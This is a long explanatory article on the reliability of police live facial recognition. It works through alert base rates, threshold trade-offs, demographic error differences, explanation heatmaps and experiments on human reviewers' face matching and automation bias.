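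Suppose a million people pass the cameras in one deployment, and 500 of them, or one in 2,000, are on the watchlist. The system raises correct alerts on 445 of those 500 and false alerts on about 175 other people, so about 72% of alerts are right. In a second deployment with the same software, threshold and number of passers-by, only one in 20,000 is on the watchlist. There are still about 175 false alerts but only about 45 correct ones, so the share of correct alerts falls to about 20%. An operator moving from the first deployment to the second should therefore expect most alerts to be wrong.

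Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* makes a common mistake when it gives the false alert rate as "1 in 5,700 matches", which would mean that almost every alert is correct. The laboratory's figure is one false alert for every 5,700 passes by people who are not on the watchlist.

The same article allows a rough check on the first scenario. Corsight said that the Essex cameras had scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, or about one for every 2,000 faces. The company reported no false matches, whereas the laboratory's rate would imply about 62. Test rates don't apply directly to street use, and a shorter watchlist or unrecorded errors could explain part of the gap.

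The share of alerts that are correct depends more on who is on the watchlist than on how long it is. The false alert rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of images, because the software compares each passer-by with every image. If police double the list by adding people who are just as likely to walk past, correct and false alerts both double and the share that are correct stays the same. If they instead add 18,000 people who are nowhere near the cameras, only the false alerts double, and the share that are correct in the first scenario falls from 72% to 56%.

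### What moving the threshold does

The laboratory's results at several thresholds show what police gain and lose by changing the threshold. The last two columns of this table apply the formula above to those results.

| Threshold | People on the watchlist caught | False alerts among other passers-by | Alerts that are right if 1 in 2,000 is on the list | Alerts that are right if 1 in 20,000 is on the list |
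|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 28% | 4% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 47% | 8% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 72% | 20% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 46% |

False alerts fall much faster than correct ones as the threshold rises. The National Physical Laboratory found that each 3.5-point increase roughly halves the number of false alerts, while the software misses only a few more of the people on the list. However, the false alert rates are rough estimates. The rate at threshold 55 is based on seven false alerts involving three people, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

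The College of Policing warns forces that focusing too closely on catching as many people on the watchlist as possible may produce more false alerts than they can manage. In Essex, the police chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need. A threshold of 51 would raise identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, which he thought was not necessarily worthwhile.

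The two percentages are hard to compare because the 1.7% applies to the few people on the watchlist and the 0.23% to everyone else. The 0.23% also seems to come from the laboratory's test list of 180,000 images, so for a list of 18,000 it would be about 0.023%. If 100,000 people pass and 50 of them are on the list, lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would catch about one more of them and produce about 23 more false alerts.

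Taylor did not support raising the threshold above 55 either, because officers might miss offenders who threaten the public. On the same assumptions, raising it from 55 to 60 would cause police to miss one or two more people on the list and would prevent about 12 false alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whom the police are looking for and what happens to the people they wrongly stop. A force might reasonably accept more false alerts to find a violent offender than to find someone who missed a court date.

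Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64, as the Metropolitan Police did, had a similar effect in Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), the earlier test of NEC's software. With the other settings unchanged, the higher threshold removed every false alert but cut the share of people caught from 85% to 79%. With a stricter threshold, reviewers have fewer wrong matches to find, but those that remain are harder to spot.

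### Image quality and demographic groups

The software calculates a score from two pictures, so anything that alters a picture can alter the score. Mansfield also ran about 4,000 searches with still images, as in retrospective facial recognition. Apart from a pair of identical twins, the highest score for two different people was 0.653. In thirteen searches, two pictures of the same person scored lower than that, typically because of reflections in glasses, shadows over the eyes or frames partly covering them, so no threshold could have separated all the right matches from all the wrong ones. The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is normal for two pictures of one person.

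The software also gives some people higher similarity scores against strangers than it gives others. One volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and Mansfield could not find the reason. If such a person lives near a regular deployment site, they could face repeated false alerts.

In live video, the location and the software's settings also affect the results. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software caught 93% of the volunteers on the test watchlist at Piccadilly Circus but 84% on one day in Oxford Street, although a different mix of volunteers may explain part of the gap. In the NEC test, letting the software use slightly poorer face images raised the share of people caught at a threshold of 0.60 from 85% to 89%, but also produced more false alerts. Two police forces can therefore use the same algorithm and threshold, yet one may get more reliable alerts than the other.

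The differences between demographic groups come mainly from how close together the network places people's templates. If the templates of one group lie closer together, strangers within that group get higher scores, and more of those pairs pass a threshold shared by all groups. An uneven mix of faces in the training data is one possible cause. A passer-by is also more likely to be falsely matched if the watchlist contains many people who look like them.

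In the Corsight test, at a threshold of 50, the software wrongly matched 2.67% of passes by Black women to the list of 180,000 images, and none by white men or women. For a list of 18,000, this implies a false alert for about one Black woman in 375, compared with one in 1,900 for all participants. If one in 2,000 people in each group were on the watchlist, about 15% of alerts on Black women would be correct, compared with 47% of alerts overall. Ten people produced all 21 false alerts at this threshold, so the figures for any group are uncertain. At 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference, but this was based on only seven false alerts.

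A reviewer can see glare or a turned head in the picture and allow for it, but can't tell from the picture whether this algorithm tends to give high scores to strangers in a particular group.

### What a likelihood ratio would add

Forensic scientists often express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. For a similarity score, this is the chance of getting the score if the two images show the same person, divided by the chance of getting it if they show different people. A ratio of 200 means the score is 200 times as likely if the images show the same person. The ratio is calibrated if it matches the ratio observed in pairs whose identities are known. Unlike a raw score, a calibrated ratio means the same thing whichever algorithm is used.

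The reviewer would multiply the ratio by the odds before the alert. With the Corsight rates, the ratio for an alert by itself is 0.89 divided by 1/5,700, or about 5,070. If one passer-by in 2,000 is on the watchlist, the odds before the alert are 1 to 1,999. The product is odds of about 2.5 to 1 that the alert is right, which is again 72%.

The advantage comes from calculating the ratio for the particular score. In the Corsight test, 2.6% of passes by people on the watchlist scored between 55 and 60. For a list of 18,000, about 0.012% of passes by other people would score in that range, which gives a ratio of about 220. Above 60, the ratio is about 17,000. If one person in 2,000 is on the list, about 10% of alerts between 55 and 60 are correct, compared with about 90% of those above 60. These estimates rest on five false alerts in the lower range and two above it, so a force should not use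 them as they stand. But they show that a score can contain useful information that an operator would probably not guess from seeing 57 on one alert and 66 on the next.

A force that wanted such ratios would need many more image pairs of known identity, taken with its own cameras in its usual light and crowds. It might need separate figures for different demographic groups. It would also have to calculate the ratio for the whole search rather than for a single comparison. With 18,000 images on the list, one false alert in 5,700 passes is roughly one error in 100 million comparisons, and an operator who saw only the second figure would think a false alert almost impossible.

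Even with a good ratio, the reviewer would still have to estimate how many wanted people are passing. The force could make this estimate in advance from earlier deployments and turn the result into a plain instruction, such as to expect most alerts in the lowest score range to be wrong.

### Whether explanation maps help

Researchers have tried to recover from the network some of the information that the score leaves out. According to *Frequency Matters* (2025), most of this work uses heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of a face that influenced the result. A map might show an operator that a match rested mainly on the eyes. It is useful only if it accurately reflects what influenced the network and helps a person tell right matches from wrong ones.

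For many methods, it is doubtful that the map faithfully reflects how the network works. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews earlier tests of such maps on other kinds of image. In some tests, the maps barely changed when researchers altered the network they were supposed to explain. In another, several methods did little better than ranking the parts of the image at random.

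Ozturk and colleagues compared methods for mapping which areas of a face matter to the similarity score. Their deletion test removed the areas marked as important and measured how far the score fell. Their insertion test revealed those areas step by step and measured how fast the score rose. On a standard set of photographs, one method scored 0.660 for insertion, practically the same as a random map's 0.658. It did better on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.481 against 0.658 for the random map. A second method, xFace, did much better on both tests but needed 2,260 runs of the network, which took 61 seconds on an ordinary processor for one pair of images. A passer-by would walk about 85 metres in that time, though faster hardware would shorten the wait.

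Ozturk and colleagues' own design avoids the extra work because the map is part of the score calculation. It divides each face into small patches, compares every patch in one picture with every patch in the other, and builds the score from the results. A pair takes about 0.3 seconds. The design also did best on both tests, but they ran those tests on pairs that showed the same person, and an operator most needs help with pairs that show different people.

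The map is also harder to read than it looks. In one set that mixed frontal and profile photographs, only about 20% of patches most closely resembled the patch in the same position in the other picture, so a bright area over the nose does not necessarily mean that the noses match. *Found in Translation* (2025) ties its maps to named facial features, which makes them easier to follow, but its findings also suggest that networks respond to the face as a whole. A list of separate features may therefore oversimplify how the network works.

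Ozturk and colleagues also note that heatmaps often look alike for correct and incorrect predictions. Even a perfectly faithful map has this problem, because a false alert usually comes from a real resemblance between two strangers, which the map will highlight. That could make an operator more confident in the wrong match.

Written explanations run the same risk. Estrada-Real and colleagues asked four vision-language models, which process both images and text, to rate the similarity of pairs of faces and justify each rating. One model gave two different people a similarity of 0.92 and described their eyes, nose and mouth as nearly identical. Its reasons were specific and fitted the pictures, but its conclusion was wrong. The models also performed poorly at the strict settings a long watchlist requires. When the researchers allowed only one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the best single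 model missed 21% of true matches, compared with about 6% for an established face recognition model.

Explanations did help with one kind of mistake. In pictures of several people, the text sometimes showed that a model had compared the wrong face. An operator could use that information quickly, because checking which person the software selected is much easier than judging whether two similar faces belong to the same person.

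## Experiments on people comparing unfamiliar faces without help

Judging whether two similar faces belong to the same person is harder than most people expect. Psychologists study this by showing volunteers two photographs side by side and asking whether they show the same person. When volunteers decide without seeing a software result, their scores indicate how much a reviewer's own judgment can add to an alert.

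### How often ordinary viewers are wrong

The average person misjudges 10–30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024). The rate depends heavily on the photographs, as two tests described in *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) illustrate. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 people judged 89.9% of pairs correctly. Its photographs are sharp, well lit and frontal, and both pictures of the same person come from a single session. In the Kent Face Matching Test, 60 people judged only 66% of pairs correctly. It pairs a passport-style portrait with a student ID photograph in which pose, light and expression vary, and the two pictures were taken almost nine months apart on average. Guessing would give about 50% on either test.

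A live alert is more like the Kent test, because the custody photograph may be years old and the person in the street is not posing for the camera.

People overestimate their ability to match strangers' faces partly because most can pick out a friend in a bad photograph and assume that the skill carries over. Megreya and Burton, in *Unfamiliar faces are not faces*, found that people who were good at matching strangers' faces were also good at matching the same faces upside down. Turning a face upside down disrupts normal face recognition, so this suggests that people compare strangers' faces more as they would two patterns.

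Accuracy also varies widely between individuals. Carragher and colleagues note that some people are consistently perfect or nearly so, while others barely do better than guessing. A police force that knows only the average therefore knows little about how accurate a particular operator is.

Comparing faces for a living does not guarantee skill at it. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, cite research in which passport officers took longer than students but were no more accurate. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave several groups a harder test, with 20 difficult pairs typical of high-quality forensic casework. The score is the chance that someone rates a random pair of faces from the same person as more alike than a random pair from different people, so guessing would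 again give 50%. Forensic examiners scored 91.0%. A combined group of 41 students and 65 London Metropolitan Police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces scored 76.2%.

The examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, or about 26 minutes per pair. Their result is evidence that people can become good at this task, but not that they can do it as quickly as a live alert requires. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* attributes examiners' skill to rigorous training and professional experience rather than innate ability alone. An LFR operator may learn much less from experience, because operators get no feedback on the alerts they dismiss.

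### What a few more seconds buy

Ozbek and Bindemann (2011), in *Exploring the time course of face matching*, showed volunteers pairs of faces for 0.2, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, or with no time limit, and tracked their eye movements. Accuracy peaked within 2 seconds, by which time people had looked at each face about twice. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), summarizing earlier research in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, report accuracy of about 60% at 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% at 2 seconds or with no limit.

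The volunteers could go on thinking after the faces disappeared, so a two-second display did not force a two-second decision. Mixing short and long displays made people worse at telling when two faces belonged to different people, even on pairs they could view for as long as they liked. Ozbek and Bindemann concluded that it is better to avoid time limits altogether when accuracy is important.

Later experiments at the University of Kent put time pressure on the whole decision. In Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues' *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (2016), students worked through 200 pairs of faces in five blocks. The pairs were easy, and half showed different people. A progress bar showed how many pairs remained, and a needle moved into a red zone if students fell behind a target average of between 2 and 10 seconds per pair. They could spend longer on a harder pair and make up the time later.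 A second group of students had a fixed target of 1, 2 or 4 seconds throughout.

Fysh and Bindemann used the same method with harder pairs. They paired high-quality portraits with student ID photographs taken at least three months earlier, and only about 8% of the pairs showed different people. Their first experiment had 80 students and their second had 60.

| Experiment | Time per pair | Correct answers |
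|---|---|---|
| Bindemann and colleagues, targets getting shorter | 10 seconds, then down to 2 | 87% at 10 seconds, 84% at 2 |
| Bindemann and colleagues, targets getting longer | 2 seconds, then up to 10 | 83% at 2 seconds, 90% at 10 |
| Bindemann and colleagues, fixed targets | 1, 2 or 4 seconds | 75% at 1 second, 85% at 2, 86% at 4 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, second experiment, pairs showing different people | 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds | about 65% at 8 seconds, 54% at 4 and at 2 |

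For clean, frontal photographs, accuracy changes little after 2 seconds. With the harder pairs, a 4-second target raised the error rate by 7 percentage points compared with a 10-second target in Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment, and by 5 points compared with a 6-second target in their second. Targets longer than 6 seconds did not reliably improve accuracy in either experiment.

Giving an ordinary reviewer 6 seconds instead of 4 might therefore prevent about one error in every 20 decisions. A passer-by walks less than 3 metres in those 2 seconds. But even with an 8-second target, the students accepted as matches about a third of the pairs that showed different people, so lack of time explains only a small part of their mistakes.

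The students did not use all the time they had, which limits what can be concluded from the flat part of the curve. With an 8-second target, they answered after about 3 seconds on average. Fysh and Bindemann suggest that the students may have lacked motivation or underestimated the difficulty. The results show the effect of having more time available, not of spending all of it comparing the faces. An operator with 10 seconds to spare may likewise decide after 3.

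Forensic examiners appear to benefit more from extra time than untrained people. In *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison*, Phillips, White and colleagues (2015) compared examiners with untrained groups, and in some tests gave people either 2 or 30 seconds to view each pair of faces. Towler and colleagues report that the examiners outperformed students only when they had 30 seconds. *Face Identification by Forensic Experts*, the UNSW Forensic Psychology Lab's account of the study, attributes this to the examiners' training in comparing faces feature by feature.

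Bindemann and colleagues criticise the design because the 2-second displays always came first and the same pairs then returned at 30 seconds. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement, although it would not obviously explain why examiners gained more than students. Because the two times are so far apart, we also cannot tell whether examiners need 8 seconds or 25 to outperform students. In *Study forensic examiners pass face matching test* (2015), UNSW adds that the photographs were high-resolution, well lit and frontal, unlike many surveillance images.

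Towler and colleagues gave the same test to seven super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability at identifying faces. The super-recognisers were more accurate than students and examiners even after 2 seconds. This suggests that some people can judge a pair of faces that quickly, though seven people is a very small sample.

Operators also have other things to do while the person keeps walking. Bindemann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with time limits of 6 and 15 seconds. The shorter limit reduced accuracy only when people also had to check details such as age, height or address. Reading why someone is on the watchlist could similarly make an LFR operator less accurate under time pressure.

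### Wrong matches that software has chosen

In the Glasgow and Kent tests, people chose the pairs of strangers because they looked alike. Face recognition software can search a far larger set of faces for a lookalike, so its wrong matches may be harder to reject.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), an early study of people who review face recognition results, examined searches of stored passport photographs, not live alerts. For each new application, the software picked the eight most similar faces from a database, and staff had to decide whether any of them was the applicant. According to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), the software could reliably find the right person among more than a million, but staff mistakes limited the success of the process.

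White and colleagues also found that trained examiners made fewer false identifications than the other groups but missed as many correct ones. Towler and colleagues later reported that students scored 46% and examiners 69% on a test of this kind. The 2015 software is now out of date, and choosing among eight faces differs from judging the single pair in a live alert. White and colleagues' study remains useful mainly as early evidence that accurate software doesn't guarantee accurate results when people make the final decision.

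Edakoth and colleagues tested a task much closer to a live alert, built from false matches by four commercial algorithms. They started with 2,290 good-quality, passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, which gave almost nine million possible comparisons. They removed twins and found pairs of different people that each algorithm would wrongly match at different security settings.

They divided these false matches into three bands:

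- The loosest band contained pairs with scores so high that only between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of different people would reach them.
- In the middle band, the range was one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.
- In the strictest band, it was one in 100,000 to one in a million.

The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs in each band for each algorithm, occasionally substituting another pair so that nobody appeared twice. They added the three same-person pairs with the lowest scores above the strictest band. Each reviewer saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person.

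The 801 reviewers were untrained volunteers. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. They had no time limit, and most finished within 10 minutes, or about 50 seconds per pair. The researchers told them nothing about the algorithm's decision or its accuracy. The results therefore measure how well people spot a wrong match without time pressure or influence from the algorithm.

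Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest. They recognised only 67% of the true pairs. These figures count "not sure" as a decision that the people were different.

Even in the strictest band, untrained people rejected about four in five false matches, a better result for human review than the baseline error rates might suggest. But this was partly because they tended to answer "different", which also led them to reject or fail to accept a third of the true pairs.

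A stricter setting still reduces the total number of errors that get past reviewers, even though they catch a smaller share of the false matches. Suppose software makes a million comparisons between different people. At the loosest setting, it would produce about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would accept roughly 90. At a setting 100 times as strict, it would produce 10, and they would accept about two.

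The choice of algorithm also affected how often people accepted false matches. All four algorithms missed no more than 1% of true matches at the settings tested. But in the strictest band, the reviewers' error rates imply that they accepted about 17% of false matches from the two algorithms whose false matches were easiest to reject, and 29% from the algorithm whose false matches were hardest. A police force that compares suppliers only on the software's own accuracy would not notice this difference.

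The reviewers' rates can be applied to a deployment in which 72 of every 100 alerts are correct. Using the strictest band, an untrained reviewer would make these decisions:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 72 correct alerts | 48 | 24 |
| 28 false alerts | 6 | 22 |

Without review, officers would approach all 100 people, 28 of them wrongly. With review, they would approach 54, six of them wrongly. The review would spare 22 people a mistaken stop, but officers would also miss 24 people they were looking for. The reviewer would be right 70 times in 100, compared with 72 for someone who accepted every alert.

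As with the choice of threshold, whether that is an improvement depends on whom the police are looking for.

Real operators may do better or worse than these figures. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to catch more false matches. Their true pairs were also the lowest-scoring available, so reviewers would probably recognise more than 67% of ordinary correct alerts. But every photograph was clean and frontal, with a neutral expression and even light, and images from a busy street are usually worse.

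The false matches in a live deployment may also be closer lookalikes than those in the experiment. The Corsight software made roughly one error in 100 million comparisons, while the strictest band in the experiment stopped at one in a million. The two rates are not directly comparable because they come from very different photographs, but Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse at stricter settings than those they tested. They also warn that a larger collection of faces is more likely to contain extremely similar people.

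### When almost every alert is right

Three-quarters of the pairs in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". Mismatches are much rarer in many police deployments. In the Metropolitan Police's 2024 figures, only about 2% of alerts were false.

People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In face matching, the concern is that a reviewer who sees one correct match after another will expect the next one to be correct too. Papesh and Goldinger reported a low-prevalence effect in face matching in their 2014 paper, *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*.

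Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates the ability to tell pairs apart from the tendency to give one answer. Edakoth and colleagues used two measures:

d′ = z(true pairs accepted) − z(false pairs accepted)

c = −½ × [z(true pairs accepted) + z(false pairs accepted)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling "same" pairs from "different" pairs. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards answering "different", and a negative c towards "same". In the strictest band, the reviewers had a d′ of 1.24 and a c of 0.18.

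Suppose that a reviewer with this d′ wants to be right as often as possible and treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. The best value of c is then the natural logarithm of the number of false alerts divided by the number of correct ones, divided by d′. As false alerts become rarer, the reviewer should accept more of everything:

| Alerts that are correct | Correct alerts accepted | False alerts accepted |
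|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 72% | 92% | 56% |
| 98% | more than 99% | 99% |

In the last row, the reviewer can tell faces apart as well as in the first, but the check gives an innocent passer-by almost no protection. Even a diligent, rested reviewer who tries to get the most decisions right will accept nearly every alert when nearly all of them are correct.

A force could change this by telling reviewers that a wrongful approach is worse than a missed match. But when 98% of alerts are correct, a reviewer would have to treat a wrongful approach as 49 times as serious as a missed match before the answers in the first row became the best choice. Reviewers that cautious would reject about a quarter of the correct alerts.

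These are calculations, and real people may not adjust their answers so neatly. Fysh and Bindemann's experiments give some idea of what people do when different-person pairs are rare. In the first experiment, students correctly rejected 74% of these pairs in the opening block but only 53% in the last, while the share of same-person pairs they recognised rose from 66% to 81%. They had become more willing to answer "same", but their ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart had changed little.

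Repetition alone may cause the drift, rather than the rarity of different-person pairs. Fysh and Bindemann did not run a comparison group that saw equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, and Bindemann and colleagues found a similar drift when half of the pairs showed different people.

That matters for LFR because alerts can be so sparse that a drift caused by rapid repetition might be weaker or absent. The effect of rarity is harder to avoid, since false alerts are so uncommon in London that an operator could work for months without seeing one. By the same reasoning, reviewers in a deployment where most alerts are wrong may become too ready to reject correct matches.

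### Small and blurred faces

Edakoth and colleagues used clean photographs, so their results don't show how well people compare faces when one is only a few pixels wide. Merino and colleagues studied this with 100 participants and 320 pairs of police custody photographs of Black and white American men. They left one picture in each pair sharp, to represent the stored police photograph, and shrank the other until the pupils were between 30 and 5 pixels apart, to represent a face from surveillance footage.

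With 10 pixels between the pupils, people were right 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing. With 5 pixels, they were right 35.9% of the time.

The experiment shows that human review fails somewhere near the bottom of the range that forces might use, so a force should not lower its minimum resolution just because the software can still produce a score. It doesn't show that operators are guessing, because faces this small should be uncommon in live alerts, given that current systems typically need at least 20 pixels between the eyes.

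Other experiments suggest that accuracy falls well before faces become that small. Merino and colleagues describe a study by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts and 50 students compared studio photographs with surveillance images. The experts were right on 94–99% of pairs with the best surveillance images but on only 45–54% with the worst. Expertise therefore did little to prevent errors when the image lacked the necessary detail. Keval and Sasse tested 80 people with CCTV stills and found that accuracy fell by about 6–18% as video quality declined. With the poorest images, participants said that they relied more on external features, such as hair, because they could not see the inner part of the face clearly, particularly on people with darker skin. External features are easy to change, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether to stop someone.

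Reviewers may not realise when an image is too poor to judge. In Merino and colleagues' experiment, average confidence was still 77% with 10 pixels between the pupils and 70.7% with 5. An instruction to reject an alert when in doubt would not have helped much, because many people who could not tell the faces apart felt little doubt. If the software withheld alerts with images below a minimum size, reviewers would not have to notice the problem themselves.

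## Experiments on people who have seen the machine's answer

Experiments that also show people a machine's answer are closer to an LFR operator's task, and can measure whether people still reject a match when the machine is wrong.

### How researchers measure automation bias

Someone who copies every answer from an accurate machine will usually be right but will never catch its errors. Researchers therefore take the pairs of faces the machine gets wrong and compare how often people accept its answer with how often people make the same mistake without seeing it.

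People can also rely on a machine too little. Human-factors researchers call it disuse when people reject a system's correct answers and misuse when they accept its errors. One person can do both within a few minutes. For a police operator, misuse leads to officers approaching the wrong person, and disuse lets a wanted person walk on.

A machine's answer can change people's sensitivity (d′) or their criterion (c). If it distracts them from the faces, they become worse at telling "same" pairs from "different" pairs, and sensitivity falls. If they look as carefully as before but accept a weaker resemblance, sensitivity stays the same and the criterion moves towards "same". Telling officers to look harder might fix distraction, but it would do less for officers who already look carefully and accept too little resemblance.

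In the experiments the machine answers either "same" or "different", but an LFR alert always means "same". A wrong "same" corresponds to a false alert. Operators never review the equivalent of a wrong "different", which is a wanted person whom the software missed. The results for wrong "same" answers therefore matter most here, though several studies report only a combined figure for both kinds of error.

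### Labels that sway people who try to ignore them

In their 2018 experiments, Fysh and Bindemann showed people on-screen answers from a made-up face-matching system. Thirty students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. Each pair had a label that read "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow. The label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the other 20%. The researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore all the labels.

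The labels influenced them anyway. Students judged 81% of same-person pairs correctly when the label was right and 72% when it was wrong. A second group of 30 students saw the same labels but had different instructions. They were to check each pair carefully, because most labels were right and some were not. The results for pairs that showed different people are the most relevant to false alerts:

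| Instruction | Rejected with a correct "different" label | Rejected with an "unresolved" label | Rejected with a wrong "same" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair carefully | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Among students who tried to ignore the labels, a wrong "same" label made little difference compared with no verdict. Among those who checked them, it cut correct rejections from 69% to 48%. This is a concern for police forces, because they ask operators to check the software's answer. However, the comparison between the two groups is weak, because the difference between them was not statistically significant when Fysh and Bindemann combined both kinds of wrongly labelled pair.

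A third experiment was designed to build trust in the labels. Another 30 students received feedback on the first 70 pairs and saw no wrong labels until the last 70. In that final block, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one for same-person pairs, and 39 points lower for different-person pairs. The 39-point figure depends on 30 answers, because each student saw only one different-person pair wrongly labelled "same" in that block. These students did significantly worse on wrongly labelled pairs than those who had tried to ignore the labels. Operators in London also see a long run of correct alerts before a false one.

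### Looking as carefully but accepting less

Fysh and Bindemann's results could not show whether labels distract people or change how much resemblance they require. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They gave volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit, and analysed the answers of 343 people. Some saw only the faces, while others read that a computer or another person had already judged each pair. Every pair carried the label "same person" for about half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different people" for the rest, so the researchers could measure how the label changed judgements of the same pair.

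| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels did not reliably change the volunteers' ability to tell the faces apart (their sensitivity), but they did change how much resemblance the volunteers needed to call two faces the same (their criterion). They needed less when a pair was labelled "same". Near the middle of the seven-point answer scale, the difference between the labels shifted answers by a full step, enough to move someone from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that two photographs showed the same person.

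In a deployment where 72 of every 100 alerts are correct, these rates imply that reviewers would wrongly accept about seven of the 28 false alerts if they saw a "same" label, compared with about five if they saw no label. They would also accept one or two more of the correct alerts. This modest effect is uncertain because the margins of error for "same" and for no label overlap. The only clear difference was between the two labels.

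Whether a label came from a person or a computer made no measurable difference to how much it swayed volunteers, although more of them said they distrusted other people's identifications than said they distrusted a computer's. An engagement officer on the street who hears that the operator in the van has accepted a match has received a second "same" label, from a colleague, and may find it just as persuasive as the computer's.

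Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, adapted the same task and added face masks to some of the photographs. People's answers moved further towards the algorithm's when the faces were masked. Other things that make a face harder to see, such as a scarf, a lowered head or a blurred image, could have a similar effect on an operator, although the experiment did not test them.

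### Better than unaided, worse than the machine

Fysh and Bindemann, like Howard and colleagues, assigned wrong labels without regard to which faces real software would get wrong, so the errors did not fall mainly on the closest lookalikes. Their invented systems were also far less accurate than modern ones, so participants had good reason to disregard them.

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) used a real face recognition network to decide which answers participants would see. In most of their five experiments, they created errors by reversing the network's answers on the face pairs closest to its threshold. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with the simulated system's answers, while a control group judged both sets alone. Most participants knew exactly how accurate the system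 was.

The most accurate system, used in two experiments, made two mistakes on 84 pairs. Carragher and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the 101 people with access to its answers averaged 75.8% correct on their own and 85.0% with help, or about 20 mistakes alone and 13 with help. If they had copied the system, they would have made two. They missed some of the system's errors and overturned many of its correct answers.

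Carragher and Hancock tested whether people catch obvious mistakes by having the system fail on the pairs that people find easiest, which more than 89% of people judge correctly without help. Participants often still failed to correct these errors. This result suggests that even easy errors can get through human review, which forces sometimes defend by saying that an officer will spot an absurd match.

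Two imperfect judges can in theory do better together than either does alone, if each tends to be right when the other is wrong. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared participants' performance with several statistical models of how people might combine their own judgement with a machine's. The participants performed about as well as some of the least efficient models predicted.

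These results challenge the assumption that adding a person to accurate software automatically makes the combination more accurate. They don't show that police would do better without the reviewer, because the experiments count wrongly accepting a pair and wrongly rejecting one as equal mistakes, and a police force may weigh them differently.

### Trust helps until the system is wrong

People differ widely in ways the averages do not show. In their 2024 study, Carragher and colleagues gave 160 Americans 40 pairs to judge alone and 40 to judge with the help of a system that was correct on 95% of them. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. Before using the system, 130 participants said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not.

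Participants who trusted the system improved more because they accepted more of its correct answers, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. On the pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 78% without its answers to 53% with them, compared with a fall from about 78% to 67% among participants who distrusted it. This comparison is preliminary, because each participant saw only two such mistakes and the researchers had not planned it. Still, it suggests that a force can't solve the problem just by telling its officers to trust the software more or to trust it less.

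Fifteen of the 160 people got every pair right, accepting all 38 of the system's correct answers and rejecting both wrong ones. Another 37 scored 95%, the same as the system, but they made different mistakes. Eight of them accepted every answer, while another eight caught both errors but overturned two correct answers. A police force that looked only at total scores would rate all 37 the same, although the eight who accepted every answer provided no check on the system.

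People who did at least as well as the system tended to be good at matching faces without help and to trust the system. This makes sense because skilled people who distrust it will overturn too many of its correct answers, and trusting people with little skill will miss its errors.

Using the software may also change how much people trust it. Participants' average trust rose slightly during the task, from 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and almost half of those who had distrusted the system said afterwards that it had helped them. An operator who works with accurate software for months could come to trust it even more, but nobody in the experiment used it for more than a few minutes.

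### Two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues varied how much time people had, which none of the experiments described so far did. Theirs is the closest test of whether time pressure makes people follow a machine's mistakes.

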